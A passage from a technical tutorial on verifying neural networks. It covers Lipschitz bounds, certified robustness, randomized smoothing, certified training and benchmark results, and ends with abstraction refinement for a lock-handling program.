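This proves the property without splitting either ReLU and without any constraint that links the two.

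## What does continuity give the verifier of a network?

Changing one bit of a program's input can send execution to unrelated code. If a program reads a command number, and 6 means "save" while 7 means "delete", a verifier can't infer its behaviour on 7 from its behaviour on 6. In most neural networks, a small change in the input can change the output only by a limited amount. If that limit is known, a verifier can draw conclusions about a whole region of inputs from a single run of the network.

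A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f, and any larger number is an upper bound on it. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a vector. The constant depends on which norm is used, such as the maximum norm (the largest absolute entry) or the Euclidean norm (ordinary length). Some programs have no Lipschitz constant. For example, a thermostat program that sets the heating to 100 below 20 degrees and to 0 otherwise has none, because its output jumps by 100 between temperatures that can be arbitrarily close together.

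The two-neuron network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. At the centre, y is 0, and every allowed input is within 1 of the centre in the maximum norm. The network's Lipschitz constant in that norm is 2, so y can rise by at most 2 from its value at the centre, which gives y ≤ 2. This is the exact maximum, while linear bounds without splitting gave only y ≤ 3. The Lipschitz constant limits decreases by the same amount, so it gives only y ≥ −2, although the true minimum is 0.

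### From a margin to a radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the highest-scoring class. Its margin on an input is the gap between the two highest scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, explains how to prove local robustness from the margin.

Suppose the scores have constant L in the Euclidean norm, and a perturbation δ of the input changes them by a vector v. Then ‖v‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖. The winner's lead over another class changes by the difference of two entries of v, which is at most √2·‖v‖. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

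‖δ‖ < margin/(√2·L).

In the maximum norm, one score can fall by L·‖δ‖ while the other rises by the same amount, so the radius is the margin divided by 2L instead of √2·L. With a margin of 2, the Euclidean radius is 1.41 when L = 1 and 0.0014 when L = 1,000.

Once the network's Lipschitz constant L is known, a robustness proof takes one run of the network and no search. The proof shows only that the answer is stable, so if the classifier mislabels an image, it will give nearby images the same wrong label.

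A large margin proves little about robustness without a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, L. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, around one photograph. The margin falls from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least 100. For a network with L = 1, the classification provably stayed the same within a distance of about 0.24 from the same photograph.

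### Multiplying the layers

Multiplying the constants of the layers bounds L with the least computation. A ReLU has constant 1. In the maximum norm, the constant of an affine layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The first layer of the two-neuron network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its constant is 2. The output layer has the single row (1, 1), so its constant is also 2. The product is 4, which proves only that y ≤ 4. Like interval bounds, this method does not account for the link between z1 and z2.

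In the Euclidean norm, an affine layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. This value is √2 for both layers, and their product, 2, is the network's exact constant in this norm. But the corners of the input square are a Euclidean distance of √2 from the centre, so the resulting bound is y ≤ 2.83. Even an exact constant can fail to prove y ≤ 2.5 if the norm doesn't suit the input region.

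Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how loose the product becomes in trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, they could estimate the true constant by computing gradients on a grid. For four layers, the product was 33 and the grid estimate was 6.6. For ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the estimate was 17.1. A grid can miss the steepest point, so the estimates are lower bounds, but Scaman and Virmaux consider them very good approximations in two dimensions.

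They attribute the gap to misalignment between layers. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out along the direction the next layer stretches most, and ReLUs can only partly align the two. In an idealised case with random directions, the product is too large by a factor of about π per activation layer. Their method, SeqLip, accounts for the misalignment between neighbouring layers and lowers the ten-layer bound to 2,463.

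For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product is 3.62 × 10^7. A margin of 10 would give a radius of about 2 × 10^−7, far less than one brightness step of an 8-bit pixel. SeqLip reduced the bound about sixfold, but nobody knew how close either figure was to the true constant.

The constants used for individual activation functions can loosen the bound further. The steepest slope of the sigmoid is 1/4, but Scaman and Virmaux list its constant as 1, and another 2018 paper, discussed below, uses 1/2. Both values are sound, but using 1/2 instead of 1/4 doubles the product at every sigmoid layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, includes corrected constants for common activation functions.

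### Bounding the gradient

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of its gradient on any piece. Let s1 and s2 be the slopes of the two ReLUs in the example, each 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Then

∂y/∂x1 = s1 + s2 and ∂y/∂x2 = s1 − s2.

For the maximum norm on the inputs, L is the largest possible sum of the absolute derivatives. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, first uses bound propagation to find which ReLUs are stable in the region of interest. It then gives each unstable ReLU the slope range [0, 1] and computes an interval for every derivative. On the full square, the derivatives lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so L ≤ 3. Treating the slopes s1 and s2 together gives a tighter bound, because |s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2| = 2·max(s1, s2), which is at most 2.

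| How L is found | L in the maximum norm | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 4 |
| Separate interval for each derivative | 3 | 3 |
| Exact constant | 2 | 2 |

This approach works best on small regions, where more ReLUs are stable and their slopes are therefore known.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats all the layers together. Take two runs of the network and write Δ for the difference between them in any quantity. A ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its pre-activation and by no more, so Δh·(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0. LipSDP combines these inequalities into a proof that |Δy| ≤ L·‖Δx‖ in the Euclidean norm. For the two-neuron network and L = 2, the proof is the identity

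4‖Δx‖² − Δy² = 4Δh1(Δz1 − Δh1) + 4Δh2(Δz2 − Δh2) + 2(Δz1 − Δh1)² + 2(Δz2 − Δh2)² + (Δh1 − Δh2)².

No term on the right can be negative, so Δy² ≤ 4‖Δx‖².

Finding the best multipliers means solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix grows with the number of neurons, and the standard formulation scales poorly with network size (Xu 2025, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*). Xu's method breaks the problem into smaller parts and narrows each neuron's slope range to the values possible in a local region.

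### Exact constants are hard to compute

To compute L exactly, an algorithm must find the activation pattern with the largest gradient. Scaman and Virmaux proved that this is NP-hard in the Euclidean norm, even with one hidden layer. Their proof reduces a known hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, to choosing which ReLUs are on. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to other norms, including the maximum norm. It also shows that the problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, so limiting the inputs helps only when there are very few.

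The constant is also hard to approximate. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under common complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost as fast as the network's size. For networks with two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any factor unless P = NP. This follows from the result of Froese and colleagues, described earlier, that it is NP-hard to tell whether a bias-free network with one hidden layer is ever positive. Adding a ReLU after the output of such a network gives a network with two hidden layers. If the original output is never positive, the new network is 0 everywhere, so its constant is 0. Otherwise its constant is positive. An estimate within any fixed factor would distinguish these cases.

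Fast algorithms can still return sound upper bounds on L. They just can't guarantee that the bounds are close.

### Networks designed to have a known constant

Designers can avoid the estimation problem by giving every layer a Euclidean constant of 1, which makes the product 1 at any depth. The standard choice is an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves all lengths, as a rotation does. Such a matrix stretches no direction more than another, so the affine layers cannot be misaligned. ReLUs still shrink some differences by setting negative values to zero, so many designs replace them with an activation that sorts pairs of values. Sorting (3, 5) into (5, 3), for example, reorders the entries without changing the vector's length.

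Other designs build the activation into the layer. In one dimension, the layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, while adding the constants of its two terms would give a bound of 3. Brau and colleagues describe several layers that generalise this formula to many dimensions.

Convolutions are harder to constrain. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. The LipNeXt network therefore uses shifts to move information between pixels and orthogonal matrices to mix channels. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) keeps orthogonal convolutions, which mix several channels, with a reported slowdown of about 10% compared with unconstrained ones.

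Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's classification is correct and provably robust at a given radius. The CIFAR-10 network had 512 million parameters and was trained with extra, synthetic images. The ImageNet networks had 2 billion parameters.

| Test set | Euclidean radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
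| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same network | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, separate network | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best unconstrained networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, so networks with the guarantee are still much less accurate on ImageNet. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the best earlier network in the comparison certified 14.2%. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet, an earlier 86-million-parameter design trained on generated images, by only half a percentage point.

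The radii are also small for large images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.0025, less than one brightness step of 1/255. A perturbation of the same length could instead change a single number by 36 steps.

Limited expressive power does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, some of these architectures can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed, bounded region. Training must also produce large margins (see the next section).

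The certificate is only as reliable as the code that computes L. Many implementations find the largest singular value with the power method, which approaches it from below. Stopping the iteration early therefore underestimates L and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which avoids this error because it approaches the value from above.

### Covering the input region

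The verifier can also use a Lipschitz bound L to prove properties of a larger region. It covers the region with balls, which are squares or cubes in the maximum norm, then runs the network at each centre and adds L times the radius to the result.

For the two-neuron network, 16 balls of radius 0.25 cover the input square, with centres at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 along each axis. The largest output at any centre is 1.5. The crude value L = 4 then gives the bound y ≤ 1.5 + 4·0.25 = 2.5, which the norm product could not give from a single centre. With L = 2, the bound is y ≤ 2.

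The number of runs does not depend on the number of neurons, but it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Covering [−1, 1]^d takes 4^d balls of radius 0.25, which is 1,024 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10^1849 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Restricting the region to the neighbourhood of one image doesn't solve the problem. If the margin supports only half the required radius, covering the neighbourhood takes 2^3072 balls of that smaller radius.

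*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a tool that computes a network's smallest and largest outputs over a box of inputs, choosing its points adaptively. Because the network is continuous, its output also takes every value between those two, whereas the thermostat program outputs only 0 or 100.

With one input, each run at a point p shows that the output at x is at least f(p) − K·|x − p|, where K is a Lipschitz bound. Together these lines form a sawtooth below the function, and DeepGO runs the network next at the lowest tooth. Setting x1 = 0 in the two-neuron network gives y = |x2|, and with K = 2 the search for the minimum proceeds as follows:

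1. Runs at −1 and 1 both return 1. The lowest tooth is −1, at x2 = 0.
2. A run at 0 returns 0. The minimum is now between −0.5 and 0, with the lowest teeth at −0.25 and 0.25.
3. Runs at those two points return 0.25, which raises the lower bound to −0.125.

When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests these searches. Each step in one input requires a complete search over the remaining ones, so ten steps per input means 10^d runs for d inputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* notes that DeepGO can handle state-of-the-art networks but is limited by the number of inputs that vary.

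DeepGO can also estimate K by taking the steepest slope between the points it has tried and multiplying it by a safety factor. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant. But if the search stops after finitely many steps, the estimate may still be too low, because the search may have missed a narrow spike between two points. A proof therefore needs a bound on K that is established separately. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same sampling rule.

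### Following the gradient to a counterexample

Gradients also help a tool refute a property. At (0.5, 0), the two-neuron network outputs 1 and its gradient is (2, 0), so increasing x1 raises y fastest. A step of 0.5 in that direction reaches (1, 0), where y = 2, so the property y ≤ 1.5 is false. Computing a gradient takes about as long as running the network a few times, even with thousands of inputs.

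The search can fail even when a counterexample exists. At (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero, so the tool has no direction to follow. Tools therefore start from many points, but Ruan and colleagues stress that a failed search does not show that no counterexample exists.

The conditions a program checks usually provide no slope for a search to follow. If a bug occurs only when a = 7, the results for a = 100 and a = 8 may look equally correct. Some testing tools construct a slope by minimising |a − 7|, the distance from satisfying the condition. This works when a smaller distance means the search is getting closer, but not for a condition such as whether a password's hash matches a stored value.

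### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one with a known Lipschitz property. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input and returns the class that the original classifier would choose most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let pA and pB be the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

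(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The proof does not require the original classifier to be continuous, because smoothing makes even a discontinuous program like the thermostat continuous. If the true temperature is t, a noisy reading is at least 20 with probability Φ((t − 20)/σ). Applying Φ⁻¹ gives (t − 20)/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ. For any classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, and the thermostat reaches this bound.

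The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. A tool also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues say that the error rate is usually below 0.1% and that each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, which is why most experiments cover at most 1,000 images. More samples can lower the error rate or increase the provable radius. If all 100,000 noisy runs agree and the permitted error is 0.1%, the radius is about 3.8σ. Increasing σ extends the radius but also makes the images harder to classify.

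### Continuous programs and discontinuous networks

Many useful programs are continuous even though they contain branches. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman showed in *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (2010) how a tool can prove this automatically. For an if-statement, the tool must show that both branches give the same result at the boundary between inputs that pass the test and inputs that fail it. A program that swaps a and b if a > b passes this check, because swapping changes nothing when a = b. Some networks with Lipschitz constant 1 use this same sorting operation as their activation.

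Loops are harder to analyze, since running one on a slightly different input may lead to different iterations. The analysis looks for points at which the two runs agree again. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied it to sorting, shortest-path and minimum-spanning-tree algorithms. Continuity can hold for one output of a program and not another. For example, the length of the shortest route through a road network changes gradually with the lengths of the roads, although the route itself can switch abruptly.

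A classifier's scores can be continuous, but its final answer jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, so robustness proofs use the scores. Some networks also contain internal jumps. A sign activation jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant there, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Hard attention reads only the position with the highest score, so it jumps when another position overtakes that one. Rounding adds small jumps to every network that runs on a computer, and a later section covers these.

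Standard dot-product attention is continuous but has no global Lipschitz constant, because its attention weights depend on the inputs. Suppose a sequence consists of the three numbers q, t and −t, and all the learned weights are 1. The output at the first position is an average of the three numbers, with attention weights proportional to e^(q·q), e^(q·t) and e^(−q·t). At q = 0 the output is 0, and its slope with respect to q is (1 + 2t²)/3. This slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without bound as t increases, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all inputs.

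Attention's slope is finite on any bounded set of inputs, so a verifier can use local bounds instead of a global one. Designers can also make attention Lipschitz by changing its formula to score pairs of positions by their negative squared distance, but the resulting bound gets worse for longer sequences. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

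## What follows from weights being set by training?

A verifier can use the intentions that programmers express in their code. A network's weights contain no such intentions because they are set by training, but training can adjust them until a proof succeeds.

### What an author supplies

If the programmer declares r in the division program as a natural number, the type gives the verifier r ≥ 0, the fact missing from the Pennsylvania lecture's invariant, and the verifier only has to check that r − b never becomes negative. An assertion can express a fact that an ordinary type does not, such as a = q·b + r at the top of the loop. The verifier checks each assertion before relying on it, so a mistaken assertion fails the check instead of producing a false proof.

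Modular structure reduces the work of verifying a program. If another program calls the division routine in 50 places, the verifier proves the routine once against its "requires" and "ensures" lines. At each call it checks that the "requires" line holds and then assumes the "ensures" line, without analysing the loop again.

The constants are also chosen for reasons that a verifier can check. If the 2 in the rounding test 2·r ≥ b were a 3, then a = 4 and b = 3 would give q = 2, and 2·3 = 6 is 2 away from 4. Both checks on the loop would still pass, but the check on the final branch would fail, so the programmer would know where to look. Much existing code has few assertions and unclear module boundaries, so verifiers often have less information to use than in this example.

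### Weights without specifications

Training sets the weights only for their joint effect on the output, so no individual weight has its own specification. In the two-neuron network, multiplying both weights into h1 by 3 and dividing its output weight by 3 leaves y unchanged for every input, so neither 1 nor 3 is the correct value. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged, and 100 neurons have about 10^158 possible orders.

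A developer therefore can't trace a counterexample to a faulty line. The two-neuron network violates the property y ≤ 1.5 at (1, 0), where y = 2. Four weights contribute to that output, and lowering any one of them to 0.5 would reduce y to 1.5. But if a developer lowers only the output weight of h1, y is still 2 at (1, −1). Lowering both output weights to 0.75 makes the property hold, but it also changes y from 1 to 0.75 at (0.5, 0), where the output already satisfied the property.

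To fix a fault in a neural network, developers in practice retrain it, which can change every weight and invalidate every earlier proof. In a conventional program, if a programmer repairs one routine without changing its contract, the proofs of the code that calls it remain valid.

People can still specify the behaviour of the whole network. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness covers inputs outside the data set. Somebody has to add that property to the training procedure.

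### Designing for proof

Developers of critical software often write programs in ways that make them easier to verify. Gerard Holzmann's *The Power of Ten* (2006), a set of coding rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, forbids recursion, requires a fixed upper limit on the number of times each loop can run, and bans memory allocation after start-up. The team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, likewise used only a subset of C. Programmers give up some convenience and sometimes speed to follow such rules, and they have to apply them by hand.

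Network developers can leave much of this work to an optimiser. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its examples. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Developers can add any quantity to the loss if they can express it as a differentiable function of the weights.

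A logical property can be translated into a loss for training. For example, y ≤ 1.5 becomes the penalty max(0, y − 1.5). Cordeiro and colleagues call this the weakest form of property-based training. The training program evaluates the penalty only at particular inputs, so a low penalty doesn't prove that the property holds at the inputs in between.

For the networks with Lipschitz constant 1 in the previous section, a proof needs only a large margin. The usual loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's lead over the other, and it falls more and more slowly as m grows. Developers can change how quickly it levels off by multiplying m by a factor τ inside the loss. An image with m = −1 then affects the weights e^τ times as strongly as one with m = 1. For τ = 10 that ratio is about 22,000, so training concentrates on misclassified images. For τ = 1 it is 2.7, so training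 continues to enlarge margins that are already positive, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. An ordinary network can lower this loss more easily by doubling its output weights, which doubles the margin but also doubles the Lipschitz constant, so the provable radius doesn't change.

A developer can also design or train a network so that a verifier has less to search. In 2021, Albarghouthi listed verification-friendly networks as one of two routes to larger proofs, and noted that fewer ReLUs help. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues had already trained networks with verification in mind in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2019). They first made the weights sparse, then added a penalty for unstable neurons. The penalty alone made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

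### Interval bounds inside the loss

Certified training puts the verifier's own bounds into the loss. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that plain intervals work well for this. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Form the box of all inputs within ε of the image. Its centre μ is the image, and its radius ρ is ε in every direction.
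2. Carry the box through each affine layer. The new centre is Wμ + c and the new radius is |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. Apply each ReLU to the two ends of its interval.
4. At the output, compute a lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class.
5. Insert these worst-case leads into the usual loss, compute the gradient and update the weights.

The result is an upper bound on the loss at every input in the box. If all the worst-case leads are positive, interval analysis has proved local robustness for that image. The bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

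The bounds become tighter because of step 2. The radius of a pre-activation is the sum of |W_ij|·ρ_j over its inputs j, so its derivative with respect to W_ij is ρ_j with the sign of W_ij. Reducing the radius therefore means moving each weight towards zero, fastest for the inputs with the widest intervals.

The two-neuron network shows the effect. Let w replace the weight 1 on x2:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2)

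h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose y is the score of class B and class A always scores 2. The training example is (0.5, 0) with label A, and ε is 0.3. At the example itself, y is 1 for every w, so the ordinary loss has no gradient in w. Over the box, the true maximum of y is 1.6 for all three values of w in the table, so class A outscores class B by at least 0.4.

| w | Range of both pre-activations | Interval bound on y | Worst-case lead | Worst-case loss |
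|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.1, 1.1] | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | [0.05, 0.95] | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0 | [0.2, 0.8] | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

All three networks are robust on this box, but interval analysis can prove it only for the last two. Training reaches such a network by gradient descent on the worst-case loss. For positive w near 1, the interval bound is 1.6 + 0.6w, and the derivative of the loss at w = 1 is 0.33. Two steps of size 1 bring w to about 0.37. The worst-case lead is then 0.18, and both ReLUs, which were unstable at the start, are on throughout the box.

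Neurons become stable because narrower intervals are less likely to include zero, even though the loss contains no term for stability. Some become stable by staying off, and those contribute nothing to the output.

At the start of training, the intervals are far too wide to be useful. If a layer has 250 inputs and its weights average 0.05 in absolute value, it multiplies the interval's radius by 12.5. Six such layers would multiply it by almost four million if the ReLUs did not cut off any part of the intervals. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with the ordinary loss and ε = 0, then gradually raised ε and the share of the worst-case loss in the total.

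Training with tighter bounds often produces networks with lower certified accuracy, even though tighter bounds would seem to be the better choice. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) attributes this to the losses that tighter relaxations produce, which are hard to minimise because they can jump or be very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

### Mixing in an attack

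Pure interval training shrinks weights that the network needs for telling classes apart, so accuracy suffers. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, reduce this effect with several mixed losses. One of them, MTL-IBP, is

(1 − α)·(loss at an attacked input) + α·(worst-case interval loss).

An attack searches the box for an input with a high loss. Because the input it finds is in the box, its loss is at most the true worst case, while the interval loss is at least the true worst case. As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves from the attack's loss to the interval loss, so for some α in between it equals the true worst case for that image.

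In the example with w = 1, the attack can find y = 1.6, which gives a loss of 0.51, while the interval loss is 0.80. With α = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.54, and its gradient with respect to w is a tenth of the previous gradient. Training can then keep a weight that helps classify other images. The intervals remain wider than after pure interval training, so the developer needs a stronger verifier, typically one that uses branch and bound, to complete the proofs.

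### Six certified networks

For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Test set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
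|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The best unconstrained networks exceed 99% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the loss is about 16 percentage points at radius 2/255 and more than 40 at 8/255. Part of that gap comes from differences in network size and training data.

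Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, and those tasks used about 35 days of computing. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can complete the proofs in a reasonable amount of computing time.

Certified accuracy counts a timeout as a failure even though the image may be robust, so the true share of robust, correctly classified images could be higher. At 2/255, that share lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

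The radius and the number of ReLUs don't fully explain the timeouts either. Both networks at 8/255 timed out far less often than those at 2/255, although their boxes are four times as wide. Misclassified images explain some of this, because a misclassified image is already a counterexample and the verifier doesn't need to search for one. But even among correctly classified images, the standard network's timeout rate is at most 2.3% at 8/255, compared with up to 7.9% at 2/255. This is probably because developers usually give the interval loss more weight when they train for a larger radius. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 and made no difference at 8/255.

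These figures also do not show that certified training makes verification harder, since the comparison includes no conventionally trained network. They depend on one verifier, its settings and the time limit. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of the tasks and deliberately favoured slow ones, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, the most of any tool, but this is not an estimate of its success rate on certified networks in general.

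### The same function with harder weights

ReluSplitter, the tool that adds unstable neurons without changing what a network computes, gives more direct evidence that difficulty depends on the weights as well as on the function. Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, illustrate it with the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), where x1 lies in [1, 4] and x2 in [1, 2]. The pre-activation lies in [3, 7], so the neuron is always on. The tool picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

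na = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3.5)

nb = ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 3.5)

nm = ReLU(na − nb + 4.5)

The difference na − nb always equals x1 + x2 − 3.5, so nm always has the same value as the original neuron, but na and nb are both unstable. This raises the number of unstable neurons in the example network from two to four, and the number of conceivable patterns for them from 4 to 16.

Li and Nguyen applied the tool to competition problems that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, and allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions. The table gives the running time as a multiple of the original.

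| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN, mean | α,β-CROWN, median | NeuralSAT, mean | NeuralSAT, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 12.61 | 1.10 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | 2.99 | 1.87 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| SRI ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 7.23 | 1.06 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

The medians are much lower than the means because many problems were so easy that start-up took most of the running time. A few became far harder, and one took α,β-CROWN 186 times as long. On the two CIFAR-10 benchmarks, 55 rewritten problems timed out, and only seven of them could be solved within 20 minutes.

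The rewriting also makes the network larger, so Li and Nguyen built control versions with the same added neurons but no added instability. For seven of the eight pairs in the table, the control took at most 1.13 times as long as the original on average. For α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet, the control took about four times as long, which means that much of the rewritten network's slowdown came from something other than instability.

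Later tools did better. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 120 ReluSplitter problems, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 52. A tool could also check for this trick, because the incoming weights of na and nb are negative multiples of each other.

Since the rewriting preserves the function, a verifier that gives contradictory answers for the two versions must contain an error. Li and Nguyen found no contradictions, but nnenum sometimes crashed on the rewritten networks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* goes further by building problems so that their correct answers are known. This method exposed a bug in a popular verifier and raised several concerns about numerical tolerances. People know why the property holds in these test problems, unlike in trained networks.

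### Changing the system to suit the proof

One objection to certified training is that somebody who wants guarantees for a 99% accurate classifier gets a proof about a different one that is 84% accurate.

Designing for proof is normal practice in software, as Holzmann's rules and seL4 show, and with both programs and networks the developer can deploy the system that the proof covers. A separate verifier checks the network's final weights, so if training fails, proofs will be missing but not false. Optimising a network for a fixed set of tests would weaken those tests as evidence, because the network could pass them and fail elsewhere, but a sound proof covers every input in its region however the developer obtained the weights.

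The comparison with software is weaker here because certified training changes the function the network computes, whereas a programmer can replace recursion with a bounded loop without changing the program's results. In the small example, y at (0.2, 0.3) falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when w falls from 1 to 0.5. For an image classifier, no specification defines which of these changes are acceptable, so developers can only measure accuracy on test images.

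Robustness may require some loss of accuracy, but much of the loss in certified networks appears to come from making their robustness provable. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 keep more than 90% standard accuracy and withstand a strong set of attacks on more than 70% of images. The certified networks above reach about 57% standard accuracy and are proven robust on about 35% of images. The comparison favours the leaderboard networks, which are much larger and use extra training data. Their true robustness may also be lower than measured, because attacks can miss counterexamples.

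Certified training also targets only the property encoded in the loss. A network trained to withstand small changes in the brightness of each pixel may have no provable robustness to rotation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that certified training methods usually support a limited range of specifications, whereas translating logical specifications into a penalty in the loss supports many more but gives weaker guarantees.

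## Can a network be abstracted and refined when its hidden neurons have no agreed meaning?

Certified training makes proofs easier by changing the network. A verifier can also leave the network unchanged and analyse a simpler model of it, adding detail only where the model is too crude to prove or disprove the property. Software verifiers have worked this way since about 2000, and they can usually find the missing detail in the program's text.

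### Abstraction refinement for a program

The method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), describes a program by predicates, which are statements about its variables that are either true or false. The program below is a simplified piece of a device driver, the software an operating system uses to control hardware such as a printer. The program locks a shared queue, handles a request if one is waiting, and uses n to count the requests.

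```
repeat:
    lock()
    old := n
    if a request is waiting:
        unlock()
        n := n + 1
until n = old
unlock()
```

The lock is free at the start. The property is that the program never takes a lock it already holds and never releases one it doesn't hold.

1. The tool begins with one predicate, "the lock is held", which comes from the property. In this abstract program n and old do not exist, so the loop test can go either way.
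2. A search of the abstract program finds a violation: take the lock, find no request, go round the loop again and take the lock a second time.
3. The tool checks that path against the real program. The path sets old to n, changes neither, and then needs n ≠ old to repeat the loop. An SMT solver reports a contradiction, so the counterexample is spurious.
4. The contradiction is about whether n = old, so the tool adds "n = old" as a second predicate. It becomes true at `old := n` and false at `n := n + 1`.
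5. In the refined program, the loop test finds either a held lock with n = old, after which the program leaves the loop and unlocks, or a free lock with n ≠ old, after which it goes back and locks. No violation remains.

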